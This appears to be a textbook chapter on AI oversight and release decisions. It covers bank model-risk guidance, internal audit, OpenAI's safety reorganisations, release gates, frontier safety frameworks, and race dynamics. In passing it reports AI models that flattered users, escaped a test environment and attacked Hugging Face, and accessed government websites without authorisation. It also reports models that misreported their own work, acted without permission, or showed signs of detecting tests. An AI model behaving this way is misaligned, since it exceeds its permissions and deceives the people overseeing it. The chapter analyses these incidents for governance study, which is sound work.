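The regulators wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and they did not treat a separate reporting line as proof of it. They suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. This is a sensible test, since the validator with the lending bonus would look independent on the organisation chart. But the result needs interpretation, because a bank with few such cases may have weak validators or good models.

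### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The regulators kept effective challenge, which now calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. They also kept inventories, validation, monitoring and audit, but they ask less of banks in several ways.

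| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines for finishing | Possible for an urgent business need, with controls such as limits on use |
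| Independence | Judged by actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines as a support | Rigour of the review matters, rather than organisational structure |

Supervisors will also not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance's emphasis on rigour over structure makes some sense, because one excellent validator may find more problems than a large department that approves everything. But supervisors can check structure much more easily than rigour, so the change may make weak reviews harder to spot.

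The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It applies to other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not to a chatbot that summarises an applicant's accounts for the loan officer, even if the summary influences the decision just as much. Banks have to choose their own controls for the chatbot. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice to banks published the same day, said that the three agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

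Text-writing systems never fitted the 2011 guidance well either, because its definition of a model required a numerical output. Some of the bank methods are also hard to apply to them, because a validator can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one but has no single correct version of a written summary to compare against. Effective challenge still works, since a bank can give someone the incentive, skill and authority to find fault with a chatbot, whether or not its regulator asks for it.

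### The three lines of defence

Many companies organise the same division of labour as three lines of defence. The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks. The second consists of risk and compliance staff, who help the first line and challenge it. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. At the invented bank, the head of lending is in the first line and the validator is in the second.

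The scheme's origins are unclear, but it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of whom said their organisation followed it. When he wrote in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor smaller AI laboratories such as OpenAI appeared to have adopted it, and he described how they could.

In Schuett's proposal, the first line consists of the managers of individual AI products or research projects, and ultimately the executive in charge of products or research. A chief risk officer leads the second line. Large companies already have risk teams that mostly deal with risks to the business, such as lawsuits, and could make them responsible for harm to society too. Laboratories would usually have to create both the second line and the third, which is an internal audit team. Schuett thinks the board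 needs internal auditors because its outside directors work part-time and otherwise depend on executives for information about the executives themselves.

Which line a team belongs to depends more on its role than on its name. Schuett puts a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for the company's compliance with the law, and in the second if it only gives advice. He is also wary of making technical safety teams the second line, since they rarely see managing the company's risks as their job. A safety team that designs a model's safeguards is arguably doing first-line work, and someone outside the team should challenge that work.

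There is little evidence that the scheme works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence he reports is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. That is a small sample, and perceived risk may fall while actual risk stays the same. Companies with three lines have still had scandals, but they may have applied the scheme badly. Its popularity is weak evidence, because regulators began recommending it after the crisis. The case for it therefore depends mainly on the argument for separation and shares that argument's weaknesses.

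### An internal audit of an AI system

The three lines determine who checks whom, but not how to carry out a check. Raji and colleagues, eight of whom worked at Google and one at the Partnership on AI, proposed a five-stage procedure for employees who audit their own company's AI before launch. They illustrated it with two invented projects at a consulting firm: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

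1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply, with little or no use of the system itself. They write an ethical review and an assessment of its social impact. The photo booth looks almost harmless at this point.

2. Mapping. They identify who built each part, interview those people, and begin a list of the ways the system could fail. The booth may not work for autistic people or for people from cultures where it is less usual to smile in photographs. With the screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could cost a child's life.

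3. Artifact collection. The auditors gather the records they need, including a model card, which describes a model's intended use and performance, and a datasheet, which describes where the data came from. If records are missing, they can sometimes make the product team write them. The booth's datasheet reveals that about 78% of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under.

4. Testing. The auditors try to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. They find that the booth works less well for groups with few faces in the data.

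5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a plan with the engineers, and compile the evidence into a report. The firm could retrain the booth's model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

The main advantage of internal auditors is their access to information. Outside auditors often see only a finished system's answers, while employees can examine the training data and earlier versions before anyone is harmed. To reduce shared blind spots, the procedure's ethical review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups.

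Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Their proposal also doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable or which systems to audit, so a company could follow all five stages and still audit only its photo booths. Both example projects are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but don't test whether it works.

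### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, now vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

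Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to Gizmodo, he also told Wired that faster training and release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. There is a good case for keeping safety researchers close to development, because they can get training methods changed while the company is still choosing them. A reviewer who first sees the model a week before launch can do little except ask for a delay.

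Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. If research and safety had separate executives, a dispute between them over a worrying test result would probably reach someone above them both. Glaese is responsible for both, so she may be able to settle the dispute before anyone more senior hears of it.

Both sides could be right, because they mean different parts of independence. The safety teams have probably gained information and lost some separation in their reporting line. Their financial incentives may not have changed much, because employees who own shares gain from a successful launch whichever executive they work for. The lost separation would matter less if people outside Glaese's teams reviewed their joint work and had the data and skill to do it well.

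It is also hard to say how much independence OpenAI gave up. TNW counts this as the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. OpenAI had also dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and its AGI Readiness team had ended in October 2024. Frequent changes also make review harder, since reviewers need time to build up standing and knowledge of past decisions. Experienced people were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. Gizmodo notes, however, that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

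A second dispute began in August over the Preparedness team, which assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson says in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the team still exists. Its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom the spokesperson calls head of safety.

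Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes a correction and an apology. Engadget understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which repeats the disputed report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development.

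Both accounts include separate leaders for separate subjects. Specialists who work close to the engineers may get a problem fixed sooner, and TNW acknowledges that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. But some risks involve several subjects at once. Shortly before the reported change, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident involved both hacking ability and a failure to contain the models. Such a risk will be neglected if each specialist assumes that a colleague is handling it. OpenAI says Jain is responsible for preventing this, alongside her other safety work.

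In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Someone there evidently still had the authority to slow a model down, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and one case is weak evidence about a process. The resignation of David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, is also hard to interpret. He blamed the company's culture and its rush from launch to launch, which is not a complaint about reporting lines (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

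The bank regulators' 2011 test would be more informative here, and applying it would require a record of the changes and delays that OpenAI's safety staff had asked for since July, including those that executives turned down.

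## Release decisions and the power to refuse

An independent, skilled and well-informed reviewer can still change nothing, because someone else usually decides whether to release the system. Most organisations hold a meeting or fill in a form before a launch, but whether that step can stop the launch depends on details that are easy to overlook until somebody wants to refuse it.

### Four tests of a binding gate

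A release gate, the point a system cannot pass until a named person or body agrees, is binding if it passes four tests:

1. The organisation fixes the criteria before anyone knows the results.
2. The evidence is complete before the decision.
3. The person or body can say no, and the system then stays where it is.
4. If anyone goes round the gate, somebody records who did it, why and for how long.

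Suppose the bank with the loan model has a committee that must approve every model. In March the committee writes down that predicted default rates must be within two percentage points of actual rates for firms of every age. In May the model turns out to be wrong by six points for young firms. Without the written limit, the head of lending could argue that six points is tolerable because few of the bank's customers are young firms, and with the launch a week away, some of the committee would probably agree.

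If the committee meets before the results for young firms arrive, it may approve the model on condition that those results are good. By the time bad results arrive, loan officers are already using the model. And if the committee can only advise, the head of lending can launch the model despite its objections.

Bypassing the committee is sometimes justified. After a flood, for example, the bank may want to lend to local shops before the committee can meet. If the bank records the bypass, the committee can see how many exceptions came before it and can end it once the emergency is over.

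A gate can pass all four tests and still let bad systems through, because its criteria may be poor. The supermarket chain fixed the 90% target for its hiring program in advance, but the target measured the wrong thing. Nobody can list every fault beforehand, so the decision-maker needs to be free to refuse a system for an unlisted reason. Approving a system that has failed a listed criterion should be much harder.

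### Algorithm review boards

Some organisations let a committee decide whether to release a system. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, universities, charities and government. The researchers chose technical staff over executives and included at least three people from each type of organisation and from each of finance, health and technology. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and ran from July to September 2023.

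Eight of the 17 described a board that reviewed algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Both finance boards and three of the health boards could stop a system. The technology and government boards could only advise, as could the fourth health board, which reviewed systems at developers' request. Of the boards that could stop a system, one needed a unanimous vote, so a single worried member could block a system, while another decided by majority and could outvote a lone objector.

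Ten interviewees attributed success to fitting the board into controls the organisation already had, the factor mentioned most often. A bank, for example, could add algorithm review to its existing system of risk management. Six mentioned support from leaders, which three of them thought mattered most. Six mentioned developers who were open to review, and six mentioned an existing habit of working under regulation.

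The most common problem, described by thirteen people, was tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said colleagues thought governance lost money by slowing development. Six said it was hard to hold anyone responsible, especially where a board had no power to refuse. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and at one of these, getting reviews on time was difficult because members put their main jobs first. Another organisation used to have all developers present their reports to the board in person, but stopped when the meetings became too hard to schedule.

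Some organisations give the release decision to one person, such as a chief AI officer. Interviewees said this was quick and made responsibility clear, but they worried about overwork, conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and what would happen when that person left.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective approaches. Their evidence is mostly the opinion of people who work with boards, since no interviewee could give a clear threshold for success. Organisations counted reviews and approvals, and one person suggested not being sued as a measure. The boards that could refuse were all in finance and health, where regulators and professional habits already support refusal. A similar board at a technology firm might not have the same authority.

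### Who decides at the AI laboratories

The developers of the most capable models explain how they make decisions in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical level of capability, or asks for deeper tests. If the model has reached either level, the group then reviews a report on safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection.

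OpenAI's Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The framework's appendix on decision-making defines Leadership as the chief executive or their designee, and allows the board of directors to reverse a decision. A board committee on safety and security oversees the process. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

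Outsiders know little about the advisory group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal led it, that the leadership rotated each year, and that the framework didn't name the members. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

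At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues comment on it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating similar risks.

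The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. Internal governance bodies judge the case. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of these bodies but did not explain which would prevail if they disagreed.

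| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board of directors |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who write the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust in some cases | No set procedure beyond the board's ordinary powers |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies | Not stated |

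At OpenAI, the safety group can't refuse a release by itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power, because both the officer and the chief executive must approve the decision, although the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. It makes sense for a chief executive to decide, since they can weigh everything at stake and answer for the result. But they are also responsible for revenue, and a board that hears about a release afterwards can stop it only by reversing the decision, which is harder than withholding consent.

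The frameworks are also weaker on criteria and complete evidence than on naming a decision-maker. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and as having much stronger protections. A company that sets its standard when such a model is close will find it hard to ignore the model's launch plans.

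Anthropic must get an outside review of some reports on its most capable models and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. It sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and Trust, so the comments may arrive after the decision. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and Trust see the report, and may later require this.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

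These frameworks deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's covers only events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model can go badly wrong without causing harm on that scale. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

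OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is fairly frank about how the update came to be released. Offline evaluations, which are automated tests on prepared questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, where a small share of users get the new version while others keep the old one, those with the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to a model before release, disliked the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

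The company therefore had to decide whether to act on good numbers or on a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because people often like flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company had therefore trained the model partly to win users' approval, which was also what the trial measured. Only the expert testers were likely to notice this problem.

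The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review rules. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users volunteer to try models early. Someone at OpenAI could already have refused the update under the old process, but the company had no agreed way to weigh testers' vague doubts against good A/B test results.

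### The Bing trial in India

An approval process can also fail because people bypass it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, through its search engine Bing, without the board's approval. He added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

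Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) also reports that the trial used GPT-4 and lacked the joint board's approval. Microsoft had at first said that the trial did not use any OpenAI model. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the trial when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told directors at a meeting that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

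These accounts depend largely on people who had fallen out with OpenAI's management, and neither company has published the joint board's records. If the accounts are right, the joint board had formal authority over releases, but Microsoft had a working copy of the model and was able to release it to users without the board's approval. A rule requiring permission works only if people remember it and choose to follow it. The companies could have made it more reliable by having the release software block public access to a new model until the board had entered its approval. Even a simple log of launches, which the directors could check against a list of approvals, would have revealed the trial sooner than a chance conversation did.

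### OpenAI's refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

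Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither report identifies who made the decision. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or a designated person would make it, but the framework's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, and these faults were in how the model behaved. OpenAI seems more likely to have applied the rule it adopted after GPT-4o, that deception can block a launch.

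It is also some evidence about July's reorganisation, which critics feared would take away safety staff's power to delay a product. In this case the staff's concerns did stop one, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

Other circumstances also made refusal easier. Beaumont reports that a week earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. The Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to the same kind of fault, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to be worse at staying within its instructions would have been hard to defend that week, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when under less scrutiny.

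Reaction outside the company was mostly favourable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision and said that people outside the company need a way to find out how it was made. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that governments should assess such models, because a company that profits from having the best model shouldn't decide alone whether it is safe.

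OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the refusal. According to Jackson, it had said it would keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model and work on the failings. That may explain why some reports called the decision a delay and others a cancellation. The refusal seems to have applied only to the larger model, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the new models' prices and performance with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that customers could already use.

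Some things had improved by November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, a result relevant to the problem of exceeding permission. The evidence on honesty is less reassuring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through the system card (OpenAI's report on the model's testing and safeguards), reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people want of it), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For instance, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but developers who use the model in other products may not benefit from those instructions.

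That fault is similar to one of the two that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have been much milder in the new model, in which case the two decisions are consistent. To check, an outsider would need the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra and would need to know how severe the fault had to be for OpenAI to refuse to release GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also compares each model mainly with its predecessor, which allows standards to slip. On the day of the refusal, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so a new model can match it and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz adds that similar scores may hide a decline, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, would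 keep standards from slipping in this way, but test scores could still hide a decline.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government rejected one of its own systems after a slower and more open process. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems and avoid the biases of its caseworkers.

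The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information contributes to a score.

Although the model left out nationality, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others when the city tested it on past cases. This can happen because other information, such as a person's history of addresses or benefits, varies with nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others, and the difference largely disappeared.

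In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also didn't reduce the number of investigations or find problems much better than caseworkers did. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, after the city had spent about €500,000.

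The pilot was the important step, because if the city had decided before it, just after the successful correction, the evidence would have looked good. The training data had only 3,400 cases, many of them chosen by caseworkers for a reason, and may have been too unlike ordinary applicants for the correction to last.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the model before the pilot, partly because they objected to treating applicants as suspects. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the pilot. The city eventually stopped because the model had failed to meet the city's own standards, so it never ruled on the council's more basic objection. Refusing the model didn't make the process fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who can also be biased.

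### Does a refusal show that the gate works?

A refusal shows that somebody can say no. How much more it reveals depends on how strong the evidence was at the time.

Suppose two companies each consider releasing 100 systems and have the same evidence about them. Tests show serious flaws in five systems. Another twenty have good test results, but experienced testers have doubts about them, and twelve of these are in fact flawed. The other 75 show no sign of problems. The strict company refuses to release any of the first 25, while the lax company refuses only the five that tested badly and two of the doubtful ones.

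Both companies always refuse to release a system when the evidence against it is damning, so such a refusal doesn't help an observer tell which company made it. When a refusal comes in a doubtful case, the odds are ten to one that the strict company made it. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the evidence is so strong that almost anyone would refuse.

By this standard, the GPT-4o update was the most revealing case, because the evidence was doubtful and OpenAI released it. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to damning, because the model had scored worse on OpenAI's existing tests during a run of public incidents. OpenAI's decision to give up a major launch is still some evidence of a good process, since a company can ignore bad results. Amsterdam's final decision was also fairly easy, because the pilot had failed. Its earlier decision to run the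 pilot is better evidence of a good process, because the model already appeared to be fixed.

An outsider judging a release gate would therefore look for debatable refusals and for releases that went ahead over someone's objection, but companies rarely publish either. The strict company also refused eight sound systems, so a gate that has never stopped a sound system is probably too lax.

### The cost of delay

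Those eight systems support the serious objection that a gate keeps useful systems from people who would benefit. The people who wait are harder to see than the people a bad system harms. If a hospital spends a year reviewing an effective alert, some patients will die whom it would have saved.

Reviews vary widely in length. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, one interviewee in finance said approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model but take two weeks to a month for a complex one. Another, in health, said full approval could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic patient records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

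A review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefit lost by waiting. As a rough example, suppose one system in ten is flawed and review catches three-quarters of the flawed ones. Suppose also that a flawed system, once released, runs for ten weeks before anyone withdraws it, and each week does three times as much harm as a sound system does good. On average, reviewing a system then prevents harm equal to 0.1 × 0.75 × 10 × 3 = 2.25 weeks of a sound system's benefit. Each week of review loses an average of 0.9 weeks of benefit, because nine systems in ten are sound. The review is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 2.25 / 0.9 = 2.5 weeks, ignoring any sound systems it rejects by mistake.

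If the harm is ten times as great, the limit rises to 25 weeks. If staff would notice the flaw and withdraw the system after one week instead of ten, the limit for the original system falls to under two days. It could therefore be right to spend a month reviewing a complicated loan model, to approve a minor one almost instantly, and to hold a long review for software that affects patients' treatment.

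How quickly an organisation withdraws a system depends on whether anyone can see the fault. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within days because many people were using the new one and its flattery was obvious. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged would have seen only an investigation, and might never have learned that a model was involved. Organisations sometimes justify a release by promising to fix problems afterwards, which is much more reasonable when the problem is a chatbot's tone than when it is an error in a score hidden from the people it affects.

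Organisations can also speed up release reviews without weakening them. Several people interviewed by Hadley and colleagues wanted boards to get involved at the planning stage, when changes are easier to make. Some boards give developers feedback at several points, or approve a system with conditions. A small pilot lets an organisation learn from real use while exposing few people to the system.

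Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra did not cause an especially long delay either. Its replacement arrived about two and a half to seven weeks after the original model's planned launch, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release it. The delay was a loss for customers who would have used the model safely, but a modest one given that the model misreported its own work.

The objection is strongest against gates that treat every system alike, and against reviewers who get the blame for a harmful release but never for a needless delay. An organisation could correct for this by recording how long each review took and what faults the reviewers found. Two participants in the 2023 study said they wanted to count the mistakes their boards caught, but neither had yet found a good way to do it.

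## Deadlines, competition and careers

Production pressure is the push from deadlines, revenue and competition to spend less time on checking. Reviews can delay a useful system, but the company decides how long testing lasts, and the people waiting for the system rarely have a say. The company pays for every week of testing but may escape much of the harm that a missed flaw would do. Pressure also comes from rivals, who might launch first, and from reward systems under which employees may earn more by launching a product than by finding a reason to wait.

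An organisation can face one of these pressures without the others. A public hospital may have no competitors, but the manager who bought its new AI alert system may still want to show results before her annual review. Making the hospital pay for more of the harm would not change her incentives much unless the hospital also changed how it assessed her work.

### What a week of testing is worth

Suppose a company has finished its usual tests on a new model and is considering another week of testing, which would cost $10 million in staff, computing and delayed sales. The extra week has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do $500 million of harm. On average it would prevent 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million of harm, so for society it is well worth the $10 million.

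But suppose the company would bear only 20% of the harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The week then saves the company an average of $5 million, so it releases the model without the extra tests.

If C is the cost of the tests, p the chance that they find the flaw, H the harm and b the share of the harm that the company bears, the company gains from testing when

b × p × H > C.

With these figures, b has to be more than 10/25, or 40%.

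The example assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about the average financial result, and can fix the flaw at no further cost. A company that feared ruin might test even if it bore less than 40% of the harm. But a start-up with $50 million can't pay for more than a tenth of the harm, however strict the courts are. The example also leaves out customers who lose something by waiting. If the delay cost them $20 million, the week would not be worthwhile for society either. Further weeks of testing are usually worth less. If a second week had a 1.5% chance of finding such a flaw, it would prevent only $7.5 million of harm on average, and releasing the model would be better for everyone.

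The $10 million figure is reasonable for a large developer. TNW reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, or about $770 million a week. A week's delay would cost such a company $10 million if it lost 1.3% of that week's sales. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business.

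Competition widens the gap between the company's interests and society's. Suppose a week's delay would also shift $20 million of profit to a rival with an equally good product. Society loses little, since customers still get what they wanted, but the week now costs the company $30 million. Even a company that expected to bear all the harm would then skip the extra tests.

### A race between developers

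That calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens when competitors respond to one another.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

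A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, when a rival would otherwise have won, is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

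s = μ/(en),

or teams take complete precautions if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The results also depend on what the teams know. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
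|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information generally make a disaster more likely. If everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity (e) is 1, the leading team lowers its precautions just enough to keep level with a rival that takes none. A team that leads by 0.3 so chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that leads by 1 can take complete precautions.

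If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team. This happens only when capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, and gradual changes in safety. A bigger limitation is that the race has one winner and one prize. Real developers release new models every few months and can recover from coming second. Precautions in the model also only slow a team down. In practice, testing can improve a product, since customers don't want a coding agent that misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

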